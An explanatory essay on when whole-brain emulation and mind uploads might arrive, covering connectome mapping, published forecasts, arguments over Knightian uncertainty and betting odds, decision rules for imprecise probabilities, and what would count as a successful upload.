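# When could whole-brain emulation arrive? Forecasts of mind uploading and the case for refusing to give odds

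## Uploads, brain emulation and uncertainty without odds

A whole-brain emulation would be a computer model of an entire brain that reproduces the brain's internal causal workings, at some chosen level of detail, and so behaves as the brain would. An upload would be an emulation of a particular person, with that person's memories and character. No one has yet emulated a human brain, and even the best models of worms and insects leave out much of what those animals' brains do. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out a roadmap for developing the technology. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the field's progress.

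Estimates of when a human brain emulation will arrive vary widely. Max Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), suggests the late 2040s. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed neuroscientists, whose median answer was about 2125. Other people decline to name a date because they think nobody has grounds for attaching odds to one. Anyone trying to settle which date is right therefore has to decide first whether the arrival of uploads is the kind of event that can be given a probability.

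### Neurons, synapses and how many there are

A brain works largely through its neurons, cells that receive signals from other cells and pass signals on, mostly by firing brief electrical pulses called spikes. A synapse is the junction where one neuron acts on another, usually by releasing a chemical that the second responds to. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a brain or brain region and their connections. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) presents the connectome of a female fruit fly, which has 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses between them, or about 390 synapses per neuron. By Schons's figures, a human neuron has several thousand synapses.

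Forecasters tend to treat four species as steps towards a human emulation. The last column below shows the state of work on each in 2025, based on Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Multiple of the row above | Wiring mapped at the level of synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | | whole nervous system, in several individuals |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | about 470 | whole brain |
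| Mouse | about 70 million | 500 | a cubic millimetre, roughly 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | about 86 billion | about 1,200 | about a cubic millimetre |

The number of neurons in the human brain is less certain than the often-repeated figure of 86 billion suggests. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that the true number could be anywhere from 61 to 99 billion. This uncertainty hardly matters for forecasting when emulation could arrive, because it is tiny compared with the 1,200-fold increase from mouse to human.

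A wiring map also records the brain at only one moment. As a brain learns, its synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and disappear, and its cells change how readily they fire. Neuroscientists call these changes plasticity. A model without plasticity might react to a sound or a face, but it would form no new lasting memories. For this reason, Zanichelli and colleagues include full plasticity, down to the growth and pruning of connections, in what they call a "minimal brain emulation".

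### How an emulation would be made

The methods that now give the finest detail destroy the brain, so it has to be preserved first. Chemicals fix the tissue to preserve its structure, and one laboratory technique, aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, adds storage at very low temperature. All brain activity stops, but that need not erase long-term memories. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues point out that people keep theirs after operations in which surgeons cool the body until the brain goes electrically silent.

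Technicians then cut the tissue into slices a few tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. An alternative, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue with a polymer until an ordinary light microscope can show the synapses. Both methods produce a lot of data. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that, at a resolution of 10 nanometres in every direction, images of a mouse brain would take up about an exabyte (a million terabytes), and images of a human brain more than two thousand times that.

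Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice and joins the pieces into a three-dimensional shape. It makes two kinds of mistake, breaking one neuron into fragments or fusing two into one, which people have to find and correct. This proofreading has been the slowest part of the process. It takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, according to Schons. At 40 hours each, proofreading the 70 million neurons of a mouse would occupy 1.4 million people for a year. Any forecast of a mouse or human connectome therefore depends on software that can do nearly all of the proofreading.

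A finished connectome still has to be turned into a working model. Electron microscope images show which neurons touch which, but very little about the molecules that determine how strongly one cell affects another. Researchers therefore write equations for each neuron. In the simplest models, a neuron adds up incoming signals and fires when the total passes a threshold; more elaborate models track the flow of ions through channels in the cell's membrane. All of them contain adjustable numbers, such as the strength of a synapse or the time a cell needs to recover after firing. Researchers fit these numbers by recording real neurons in a living animal, then adjusting the model until its neurons do what the real ones did. They also add rules for plasticity at this stage.

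Recordings of neural activity are scarce. Nobody has recorded every neuron in any animal at once, and the best attempt in the 300-neuron worm captured about half of them. To emulate a human brain, builders would have to infer most of the numbers they need from its structure, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe inferring function from structure as an unsolved problem.

Finally, the model has to run with a simulated or robotic body that feeds it sights and sounds and carries out its movements. Comparing the result with the original animal shows where the model is wrong. In 2024 a group at Berkeley built a small-scale version of this from the fruit fly connectome. When they fed simulated sugar signals into its taste neurons, activity spread along the wiring and produced a feeding response that matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. As Schons notes, most of the virtual brain was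 switched off at the time, and the model could not fly, court or learn.

The brain's size is less of an obstacle than a newcomer might expect. Also in 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on some 14,000 graphics processors at 1/120th of natural speed. But they had extrapolated its wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's head, which was far too coarse to show individual cells. Because the connections were largely guessed, the model was not an emulation of that researcher's brain.

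### Uploads, generic emulations and imitations

A program can behave like a person without working like one. Sandberg and Bostrom use "simulation" for a model that matches outward results and "emulation" for a model that matches the internal causes of those results. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions well enough to fool readers. But if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the brain that produced it. An emulation would remember the event or fail to, for the same reasons as the writer. AI imitations of particular people are therefore not uploads in the sense used here, however good they become.

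Emulations can also be divided into generic and individual ones. A generic emulation draws on data from many brains and copies no one individual. To meet the roadmap's test, it must show the full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species. The test for an individual emulation is much stricter. Its activity must resemble that of one particular brain more than any other, and it must keep most of that brain's memories and skills. If the original was a familiar animal, that animal should be recognisable in the copy.

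A generic emulation and an upload need different data. Builders of a generic emulation can take wiring from one brain and recordings from fifty others, and fill gaps with averages. An upload can't rely on averages wherever they would remove what made the person different. Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic for this reason, and treats the transfer of a whole identity as a more speculative further step. Many writers use "uploading" loosely for all of whole-brain emulation, so a date for "human brain emulation" may not be a date for an upload.

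### What "50% by 2064" means

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, estimated a 50% chance of emulation before 2064, "if it ever arrives". That year is a median, with half of the probability before it and half after, so a newspaper headline such as "mind uploading by 2064" would be wrong. If emulation arrived in 2050 or 2110, the date by itself would not show that the forecast was bad.

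A median gives no idea of how unsure the forecaster is, so careful forecasts add a range. For a mouse, the survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues produced 10% by 2045, 50% by 2065 and 90% by 2095. The 10–90% range is thus 2045 to 2095, with one chance in ten that the event comes earlier and one in ten that it comes later or never. (The word "median" does double duty in surveys. Each neuroscientist gave a personal 50% year, and the published figure is the middle one when all those years stand in order.)

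Sandberg's phrase "if it ever arrives" makes his forecast conditional: it holds only on the assumption that emulation does arrive at some point. An unconditional forecast has to include the possibility that it never does. The step from one to the other is a multiplication. Write *q* for the probability that emulation ever arrives; then

probability by 2064 = *q* × 50%.

Someone who sets *q* at 80% should give 40% for 2064, and their median year falls some years later. If *q* is below 50%, there is no median year, because the total probability never reaches half. The neuroscientists in the survey could answer "Never", so their figures are unconditional and not directly comparable with Sandberg's.

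The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, wrote in May 2026 that scientists now see human emulation as "a matter of when, not if", probably a few decades away. That is close to setting *q* at 100%, but the article reports on a 2025 review co-written by one of the institute's own investigators, so it is hardly an independent opinion. Sandberg plotted a curve of arrival dates but gave no value for *q*. He wrote that there will be no emulation if brains turn out not to be computable or if no scan can pick up what matters, and that the probability of this cannot be estimated.

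### Risk and uncertainty

The case for giving neither odds nor dates borrows its vocabulary from the economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) sorted probabilities by how a person could come to know them. A perfect die has six equal faces, so arithmetic gives each a one-in-six chance, and there is no need to throw the die to check. To find the chance that a house burns down, an insurer has to count fires among many similar houses. The resulting rate doesn't show which house will burn, but over enough policies the losses are steady enough for the insurer to treat them as a fixed cost.

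For other decisions, nobody can calculate the odds or estimate them by counting past cases. Knight's example was a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory, where the circumstances are so particular that no adequate set of similar cases exists. The manufacturer will still form a view and feel more or less confident in it, perhaps even expressing that confidence as a fraction. Knight accepted that people decide this way, but denied that the fraction measures any objective chance of being right. In his next chapter, he used "risk" for situations where the odds are measurable and "uncertainty" for those where they are not. Economists now call the second Knightian uncertainty.

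He saw a continuum between the insurer's table and the wholly unique judgement, and he doubted that a case with no basis for comparison at all ever comes up. He also conceded that whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no difference to how a person facing one isolated case acts.

Both concessions bear on uploads. There are no past uploads from which to calculate odds, but there are past cases that resemble parts of the job: completed connectomes, falling costs per neuron, decades of computing prices, and other technologies that experts once tried to date. If some of these are similar enough to count as a reference class, meaning a set of past cases from which to judge a new one, a forecaster can work somewhat as an insurer does, with much wider margins of error. If none are, "50% by 2064" is stated as a probability but rests only on somebody's confidence. The first upload will also happen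 once or not at all, and Knight himself accepted that in an isolated case, the distinction between risk and uncertainty may be of no use to a person deciding what to do.

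## The refusal to give a probability, and the arguments for and against it

In June 2015 a user of LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, asked other members how confident they were that brain scans of any resolution would be enough to create an emulated human mind, and how much computer memory such a mind would need. The user wanted the answers for thinking about an economy with emulated workers, where it matters a good deal when the first one comes online and what it costs to run. Two people gave figures for the memory. One had heard "multiple petabytes" (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes). The other multiplied 100 billion neurons by 10,000 synapses each and by a kilobyte per synapse (a "wild guess"), which comes to an exabyte, or a thousand petabytes.

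Another member declined to give any figure, taking a position of "hardcore Knightian uncertainty" on uploads. This commenter had no estimate of when they would arrive and would not believe anyone else's. The commenter added that brain scanning might not be able to produce an upload at all, and that it was certainly wrong to see uploads as inevitable and delayed only by missing technology.

*Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) reports that the economist Robin Hanson wanted the same figures that summer. He asked for rough numbers on the brain's memory and computing capacity for *The Age of Em*, his book about a society of emulated minds. He didn't need a date, because the book's premise was only that emulation might come one day, perhaps in the far future. Some of the economics can therefore go ahead without a forecast, but a person deciding what to do this decade is worse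 off without one.

### Three claims in one refusal

The comment packs together three claims, and a person can hold any one of them without the other two.

Someone who says "I have no estimate" is describing their own state of mind. Most people, for example, have no estimate of when a particular bridge in a foreign city will need replacing, but they would accept the city engineer's.

Disbelieving everybody else's estimate is a much bolder position, because it concerns evidence that other people hold. Equitable Growth's *Follow-Up Musings on the Philosophy of Probability* (2014) gives the natural answer for a Bayesian, someone who expresses beliefs as probabilities and revises them as evidence comes in. If somebody with different information thinks the probability is X, that is itself evidence, and it should move one's own estimate towards X. Anyone who refuses to make that adjustment has to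 argue that forecasters' dates carry no information about the real date.

Part of that argument comes from the related debate over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody can score forecasters on a one-time event that has not happened. Skill on short-term, well-defined questions also may not carry over to long-term, vague ones. They rate predictions of specific years as a weak signal, but they take the general movement of AGI forecasts towards earlier dates seriously. A missing track record is a reason to give a forecast little weight, but not to ignore it.

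A more ambitious argument for refusing is that discoveries cannot be predicted. Nobody yet knows how to infer what a neuron does from its structure, and a person who could say how that problem will be solved would already have solved most of it. The philosopher Karl Popper argued along these lines that no scientific method can predict the future growth of knowledge. The argument does not extend to dates, though, because someone with no idea how a problem will be solved can still count how long similar problems stayed open. People can still disagree about whether those problems are similar enough, and Sandberg has remarked that the right reference class becomes known too late to help.

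The doubt about brain scanning is different again, because it concerns brains and physics. Someone who has this doubt can still give odds, for example by putting 30% on "never". And someone certain that uploads are possible might still think no date for them is justified.

*The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (Aaronson, 2013) explores one reason for the doubt, which is that chaos, the limits of quantum measurement or some other obstruction might prevent anyone from copying a mind perfectly. This matters to Aaronson, a computer scientist, because copying would create puzzles that he finds hard to avoid any other way. Suppose an experimenter tosses a fair coin while you sleep and makes a thousand copies of you if it lands heads. When you wake, should you bet on heads at even odds, or at a thousand to one because so many more of you would be waking up? He insists that such puzzles are not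 evidence that copying is impossible. He also considers the evidence overwhelming that the brain's large-scale computation is classical, though the brain might amplify microscopic quantum effects.

Aaronson's question is narrower than the commenter's. He asks about a copy or predictor that could give accurate probabilities for everything a person might do and could be made without destroying the original. An upload made from a sliced brain doesn't have to meet either condition, so it could be physically possible even if the copy Aaronson describes is not.

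He gives no odds on copyability in that discussion. Sandberg declines to give a probability only for whether emulation will ever arrive, so a reader can accept his dates and also decline to give that probability.

### What Knight and Keynes denied

Knight noticed that the manufacturer in his example both estimates how the venture will turn out and judges how far to trust that estimate. Knight thought that the manufacturer's actions depend as much on this trust as on the estimate. A single probability does not express the trust separately, and much of the later argument is about whether it needs to.

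Sunstein (2024) recounts in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* that John Maynard Keynes independently drew a similar distinction, also in 1921. The best-known version is in Keynes's 1937 article defending his *General Theory*. He wrote that roulette is not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy is slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately uncertain. He reserved the term for matters such as the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead, or when a new invention would become obsolete. For these he saw no scientific basis for calculating any probability: "We simply do not know."

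Uploads would fit on Keynes's list, since most forecasts of them look further ahead than his twenty years and the invention does not exist yet. But Keynes also admitted that people have to act anyway, and that they behave as if they had multiplied each possible gain and loss by its probability and added up the results. He thought this a polite pretence, while the Bayesians thought the behaviour was what mattered.

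### Betting, and the case that everyone has odds

In 1926 Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, proposed measuring a person's degree of belief by offering them bets. He thought that "all our lives we are in a sense betting". A person who walks to the station is betting that the train will run, and would stay at home if they didn't believe it strongly enough.

One could measure your credence that uploads will exist by 2075 with a hypothetical ticket that pays $1 if they do and nothing otherwise. Your credence is the price at which you would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket, so a price of $0.20 means a credence of 20%.

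The mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed in 1937 why such prices have to obey the rules of probability. If a second ticket pays 1 when uploads do *not* exist by 2075, exactly one of the two tickets will pay. If your prices are 0.2 and 0.6, an opponent can buy both tickets from you for 0.8 and collect 1 whatever happens. If your prices add up to more than 1, the opponent can sell you both and still be sure of a profit. You avoid a guaranteed loss only if the prices add up to exactly 1.

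De Finetti's argument works against anyone who names a single price for both buying and selling. A refuser can instead offer to buy the upload ticket at 0.02 or less and sell it at 0.4 or more. For the opposite ticket, the matching prices are 0.6 and 0.98. Anyone who buys both tickets from the refuser pays 1.38 to collect 1, and anyone who sells both to the refuser receives 0.62 and has to pay out 1. The refuser avoids a guaranteed loss without being irrational, but will sit out many trades.

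In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage gave an argument that doesn't involve bookmakers. He started from rules that a person's choices should obey, such as not preferring both A to B and B to A. The most important rule is the sure-thing principle. If two options have the same result when some event doesn't happen, the choice between them should depend only on their results when it does. Savage proved that anyone whose choices obey all his rules acts as if maximising expected utility, calculated with one definite set of probabilities. Utility measures how much the person cares about each result, and it need not be proportional to money. An observer who saw enough of the person's choices could work out the probabilities.

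If Savage is right, the LessWrong commenter has odds on uploads, admitted or not, so long as the commenter's choices are consistent. Those odds may still be bad, since a person can put either 1% or 99% on uploads by 2075 and pass all of Savage's tests. His theorem is an argument against "I have no estimate" but not against "I will disbelieve yours". Savage also meant the theory for what he called small worlds, in which a person can list the possible results of each choice, and a world with uploads isn't one of them. He thought it ridiculous to demand such a list for a whole life.

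In the LessWrong post *Knightian uncertainty*, Nate Soares (2014) makes the modern case against refusing to give a probability. He argues that you cannot decline every bet, because doing nothing, stalling and looking for more information are all actions with consequences. He thinks that when people talk of Knightian uncertainty, they mean that their credences are imprecise, that they have failed to think of every possibility, or that they expect the future to surprise them. In his view, these are all facts about the person, and giving them special treatment in a decision means treating one's own ignorance as a feature of the world.

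A Bayesian can also be cautious. Soares would give up a dollar of expected winnings to avoid one chance in a thousand of losing $898, because the pain of the loss would outweigh the pleasure of the extra money. *A Bayesian Model of Knightian Uncertainty* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2012) shows how caution can arise when a person is unsure about the process that generates their future income. Someone who can save and borrow can even out good and bad years, but an error about the process affects every year, so they may take precautions that look excessive to an observer.

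A fund that buys 100 options on unrelated inventions, each with a 21% chance of success, can expect about 21 to pay. If it buys 100 options on uploads instead, either all of them pay or none do. The average return is the same, but a fund manager has good reason to dislike the second portfolio and can still use ordinary probabilities.

Ngo (2023), in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, suggests a practical compromise in which forecasters give a number but adjust it for the flaws their model of the world probably has. Someone who can't imagine any future in which humans cooperate with aliens should still report perhaps 10% or 30%, and nothing near zero. The same adjustment can be applied to uploads. If a forecaster's model gives 50% by some date, but the forecaster trusts the model 60% and would say 10% without it, the number to report is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10%, or 34%. Someone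 who refuses to give odds can fairly object that the 60% rests only on the forecaster's judgement.

### Ellsberg's urns

Daniel Ellsberg published the standard counterexample to Savage in 1961. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black. Another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. You win $100 if you correctly name the colour of a ball drawn from one of them. Many people don't care which colour they bet on, but prefer to draw from the first urn whichever colour they choose.

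No single probability of drawing red from the unknown urn can explain why someone would prefer the known urn for bets on either color. That preference implies that red and black each have less than a 50% chance in the unknown urn, but the two chances must add up to 100%. The *Decision under Uncertainty survey* (2019) notes that later experiments confirmed the tendency to prefer the known urn, which economists call ambiguity aversion.

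In another of Ellsberg's examples, most people's choices directly violate Savage's sure-thing principle. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The second pair of bets is the first with a prize for yellow added to both, so under the principle the preference should not flip.

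People may prefer the known urn because they suspect that whoever filled the other one might have done so to make them lose. A careful Bayesian would worry about that too. But a player can remove this risk by tossing a fair coin to choose between red and black. The chance of winning is then exactly 50% whatever the mixture, the same as in the known urn. Anyone who still pays extra for the known urn is paying for something other than a better chance of winning.

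A probability may leave out how much trust to place in it, which Knight wrote about. Suppose you know that one urn is half red, but you don't know the mixture in another. Drawing a few balls and putting them back tells you nothing new about the first urn's mixture, while ten red balls in a row from the second should change your estimate considerably. Before any draws, 50% is the right betting price for red from either urn, so the number doesn't show this difference. A Bayesian can record it by spreading belief over all the possible mixtures, though *Towards a Bayesian theory of second-order uncertainty* reports a widespread view that ordinary probability still represents ignorance badly.

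The experiments establish only how people choose, so a Bayesian can regard ambiguity aversion as a common error, like misjudging the odds on a long shot.

### One decision under several rules

Imprecise probability is a middle position between giving a single probability and giving none. A person gives a range, or more generally a set of probabilities, and refuses to narrow it further than the evidence allows. For example, someone might give a range of 0.02 to 0.4 for uploads by 2075.

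Now suppose that an option costs 1 and pays 10 if uploads exist by 2075. (Both figures are in today's values. This matters, because money that grows tenfold in 49 years has earned only 4.8% a year.) With probability *p*, the expected gain is

10*p* − 1,

which is zero at *p* = 0.1. A forecaster with a single number buys if that number is above 10% and declines if it is below.

A person with a range of probabilities needs another rule. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler worked out the most influential one in 1989. The person calculates each option's expected gain at every probability in the range, then chooses the option whose lowest figure is highest. This accounts for the choices of Ellsberg's players. If the unknown urn might hold anywhere from 40 to 60 red balls, a bet on either colour has a lowest expected gain of $40, compared with $50 for the known urn. In the upload decision, the lowest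 figure is −0.8 for buying and 0 for declining, so the person declines.

Minimax regret, which Savage himself proposed in 1951, leads to the opposite choice. Regret is the gap between what you get and what the best available choice would have given you. Buying has a regret of 0.8 if *p* = 0.02, and declining has a regret of 3 if *p* = 0.4. Buying has the smaller maximum regret, so the person buys.

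| Way of deciding | Buying | Declining | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gain at 2% | −0.8 | 0 | decline |
| Expected gain at 10% | 0 | 0 | either |
| Expected gain at 21%, the middle of the range | +1.1 | 0 | buy |
| Expected gain at 40% | +3 | 0 | buy |
| Lowest expected gain in the range | −0.8 | 0 | decline |
| Largest regret in the range | 0.8 | 3 | buy |

A still more permissive rule, maximality, forbids an option only when some other option beats it at every probability in the range. Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* uses the rule to question whether people trying to do the most good can rank their options. In this case, maximality permits both buying and declining. That is arguably an honest answer, but the person still has to choose one.

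With two options like these, minimax regret still depends on a single number, because the person buys exactly when the midpoint of their range is above 10%. Someone who refuses to give a single probability but whose range has a midpoint of 21% therefore makes the same choice as a forecaster who says 21%. The person could instead ignore the range and compare outcomes directly. Buying costs 1 if uploads fail to arrive, and declining forgoes 9 if they do, so this method also favours buying. But it ignores probability, so it would favour buying just as strongly if the payout depended on something almost certain not to happen.

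Soares also describes several problems with the worst-case rule. In one of his games, you have one of two boxes, but don't know which, and must open one of its two drawers. One drawer gives you $2 or $10, depending on the box. The other holds a gamble that loses $1,000 ninety-nine times in a hundred, but its rare prize is big enough to make it the better bet on average in the worse box. Someone following the worst-case rule assumes they have the worse box and takes the gamble, so being cautious about the unknown box leads them to accept a 99% chance of losing $1,000. A defender of the rule could reply that money should be valued by how much it matters to the player, which might well remove the gamble's advantage. Soares would agree, but then most of the caution comes from how the player values money rather than from the rule.

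Another objection is that the bounds of the range also need justifying. Somebody who could not justify 21% now has to justify both 2% and 40%. This hardly matters in this decision, because under the worst-case rule any lower bound below 10% gives the same result. But if the option paid 50, the break-even probability would be 2%, and the choice would depend on whether the lower bound was 1% or 3%.

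### Elga's two bets

Adam Elga, a philosopher at Princeton, argued in 2010 that credences should be sharp, meaning single probabilities rather than ranges. He imagines a person who is offered two bets on the same claim, one right after the other. The first loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a $5 profit, but a person whose credence spans a wide enough range may decline each bet and so miss the $5.

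The same thing can happen with uploads. The option that costs 1 and pays 10 gains 9 if uploads arrive by 2075 and loses 1 if they don't. A bet against uploads loses 8 if they arrive by then and gains 2 if they don't. Together they gain 1 either way. If the probability range is 2% to 40%, the worst-case expected gain is −0.8 for the option and −2 for the bet, so a person who follows the worst-case rule and considers them separately declines both. Anyone with a single probability would accept at least one, because the option has a positive expected gain above 10% and the bet has one below 20%.

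Defenders of ranges can point out that the worst-case rule accepts both offers when they are made together, because the pair gains 1 at every probability. Offers made in sequence are harder to handle. One possible answer is that a person who declined the option must accept the bet that follows. Elga objects that two people with the same range, the same money and the same offer might then be required to act differently because of something one of them declined yesterday. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele replied in 2014 that his conditions were too strong, and that a person with imprecise credences can still make reasonable sequences of choices. If people are allowed to make plans and stick to them, they can reasonably take yesterday's decision into account.

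The reply seems adequate for a careful individual, but less so for an organisation. If nobody reviews both decisions, one department might follow the worst-case rule and turn down research on emulation because it may never arrive, while another follows the same rule and turns down a project that emulation would make worthless.

The worst-case rule can also make you want to avoid information. Suppose a fair coin decides which of the two upload bets you get. If you must commit before the toss, your expected gain is 0.5 at every probability in the range, so you accept. If you see the coin first, the rule makes you decline whichever bet comes up, so you gain nothing. You would therefore pay up to 0.5 not to look. That is hard to defend in a rule that appealed because it seemed prudent, although here too a person who can stick to a plan avoids the problem.

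### What refused bets give away

Refusing to answer a question about uploads is easy, but refusing every bet on them without revealing anything about one's probabilities is much harder. Suppose someone is offered a series of $1 tickets that pay $10, $1,000 and $1 million if uploads exist by 2075. The $10 ticket breaks even at a probability of 10%, and the $1,000 ticket at 0.1%. If they turn down the first and accept the second, they have revealed that the lowest probability they take seriously is between 0.1% and 10%. Further offers will narrow that range.

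Someone who refuses to bet even at million-to-one odds is in a more awkward position. Either they think the chance is below one in a million, which is an extremely confident forecast, or their range of probabilities extends practically to zero. Soares illustrates the second case with a tennis match between two badly mismatched players, where you don't know which is better. The match is over, so in one sense your credence that a given player won should be either 0% or 100%. If you treat those as the ends of your range and follow the worst-case rule, you will refuse to back either player even at a billion to one.

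Hardly anyone who claims total ignorance about uploads would hesitate to bet that none will exist next Friday, and most would give good odds against one existing by 2030. So people who say they have no estimate are nearly always exaggerating. They have a firm opinion about the near future that gets steadily vaguer for later dates, and for 2075 it may be too vague to be useful to anyone building economic models.

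Declining one real bet reveals much less than these imaginary ladders do. Under Soares's post, a commenter describes tossing a coin and looking at it without showing you. You believe heads has a 50% chance, but you would be foolish to let the commenter choose a side and bet against you. Anyone who offers a large bet on uploads may likewise know something you don't about the latest experiments. A person might also decline because of the wait. At 5% interest, 1 grows to about 11 by 2075, so someone with no view about brains might turn down a ticket that pays 10 in 2075, though interest wouldn't explain turning down one that pays a million.

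### Planning without odds

If the choice between buying and declining depends only on whether the chance is above 10%, a decision-maker doesn't need to know the exact chance. Robust decision making starts from this observation. Robert Lempert and colleagues developed the method at RAND for cases of deep uncertainty, where people do not know or cannot agree on the right model or the probabilities. Their 2003 book, *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, set it out for long-term policy.

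Lempert's analysts start with a plan, rather than with the usual forecast of what is likely to happen. They run the plan on a computer through hundreds or thousands of possible futures, each with different assumptions, and look for what the futures in which it does badly have in common, often using regret as the measure. Then they change the plan to cover those weaknesses and run it again. Probabilities come in late, if at all, and through an easier question: how likely would the bad futures have to be before we preferred another plan? People who could never agree on a median year might agree that a chance is well above 10%, or well below.

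Often the best change is to postpone part of the decision. Suppose that by 2045 an attempt to emulate a mouse will have shown whether the chance of uploads by 2075 is 2% or 40%, and that the option will still cost 1. Someone who waits will buy at 40%, for an expected gain of 3, and decline at 2%, for 0. Buying today gives 3 or −0.8, and declining for good gives 0 in both cases. Waiting is at least as good as either choice whatever the experiment shows, so there is no need to estimate how likely each result is. Equitable Growth makes the same recommendation in general terms: a Bayesian who expects new information should leave the bet open, if possible, rather than accept or reject it now. The example's assumptions favor waiting, however. The price might rise as soon as the mouse work succeeds, and the experiment might settle nothing.

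Sarma and colleagues give similar advice for AGI. They want planners to stop arguing over precise probabilities and use forecasts to build scenarios. A military staff prepares for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because the war is plausible, would matter enormously and would take a long time to prepare for. They also complain that a bare forecast is often useless, because someone who learns only that an event has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether they could do anything to change that.

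They then separate spending that is worthwhile on any timeline, such as building technical expertise and ways to measure progress, from policies that make sense only if AGI comes early or only if it comes late. The same distinction applies to work on emulation. Better software for tracing neurons is useful to neuroscientists even if no upload ever runs, but a computing centre built specially to house uploads makes sense only if they arrive around the expected date.

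For the policies that do depend on timing, Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete triggers for reassessment, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own or automating more than half of AI research. They later warn against letting such indicators set off a response automatically. AI had already passed several milestones that would once have seemed remarkable, and policy did not change dramatically after any of them. People find it hard to specify a threshold in advance, and they argue about what it means once AI has crossed it. The two recommendations are consistent if reaching a trigger requires people to review their plans but does not determine what they do next.

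They also caution that the argument from the great harm of being unprepared, taken far enough, can justify almost any amount of precautionary spending. This is the unicorn problem again, because a planner who considers only the size of a possible loss and not its probability has no reason to limit spending. Planning without precise odds still requires someone to dismiss some scenarios as too unlikely, which is a rough judgement of probability.

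A trigger is also useful only if it leaves enough time to prepare. Sarma and colleagues accept that if AGI arrives within a few years, many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready. Waiting for a mouse emulation before preparing for human ones works only if the step from mouse to human takes longer than the preparations.

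## What would count as an upload

Anyone who takes bets on whether uploads will exist by 2075 will eventually have to decide whether they do. This question has already come up for fruit flies. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) announced that his San Francisco company, Eon Systems, had made "a real uploaded animal". Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, called the company's video misleading and expected a true fly upload to take many more years, possibly decades. Both men were talking about the same program, but they disagreed about what a program has to do to count as an upload.

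### Relatives, employers and neuroscientists

When a LessWrong user asked in 2015 how much memory an emulated mind would need, another member asked what would count as success. The member wondered whether the original person, the relatives or a panel of experts would have to accept the copy, and whether the experts would have to be unanimous. The member then compared two systems, one that convinces a couple of ageing relatives that a grandmother is now in the computer, and one that lets a team of scientists keep working with a colleague who has died. The member would not have been surprised if the first needed a million times less memory and computing power than the second.

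That was a guess, but it shows roughly how much the definition of an upload can change a forecast date. If the price of computing halves every two years, a millionfold fall takes 20 halvings, or 40 years. So if hardware were the only obstacle, two people who agreed about all the science could give dates 40 years apart, because one was thinking of granny and the other of the scientist.

Granny's relatives could try to settle the easier case by chatting with the copy, but the same member pointed out that some people have such detailed Facebook timelines that a program could fool the very gullible without any scan. A fair test would compare the copy with a rival, such as an imitation trained on granny's letters and posts, and the copy would have to do clearly better. Testers could also ask a few hundred private questions about things granny had never written down. She would seal the answers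 before technicians preserved her brain, because a scan that destroys the brain leaves no original to ask.

The user who started the thread preferred a standard based on work. An upload running at normal speed should be able to do the same jobs as the original equally well, from light office work to academic research, except for physical labour. An employer could check this within months by comparing the copy's work with the original's. This is also the right event to put a date on for anyone modelling an economy of emulated workers. But software can do a person's job without copying anybody. Another member recalled that "computer" used to be a human job, and the machines that took over the calculations were not uploads of the people who had done them.

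Neuroscientists tend to judge an emulation by its internal workings. Zanichelli and colleagues require the internal causes to match only "at a chosen level of biophysical detail". A team that models whole neurons and a team that models ion channels could therefore each claim an emulation at its own level, perhaps decades apart.

They reduce this freedom by first checking a model's wiring, the share of neurons it includes, its cell types, its plasticity, how it represents each neuron, its time resolution, and its neuromodulation (chemical signals that change how whole groups of neurons respond). They call a model "whole brain" only if it has at least 90% of the neurons. A model that passes is still only a candidate. To find out how faithful it is, testers would hold back some recordings of the real brain and see whether the model predicts them. They would also silence or stimulate chosen neurons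 in both the animal and the model and compare the reactions, then compare behaviour in a body. Nobody has agreed on a standard set of tests or a pass mark.

No one could run the full test on a person, either. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings of single cells in large brains to stay limited for the foreseeable future. Somebody might therefore build a human emulation that meets their definition years before anyone could show that it does. The only evidence would be indirect, namely that the same method had worked in flies and mice and that the copy talked and remembered as it should.

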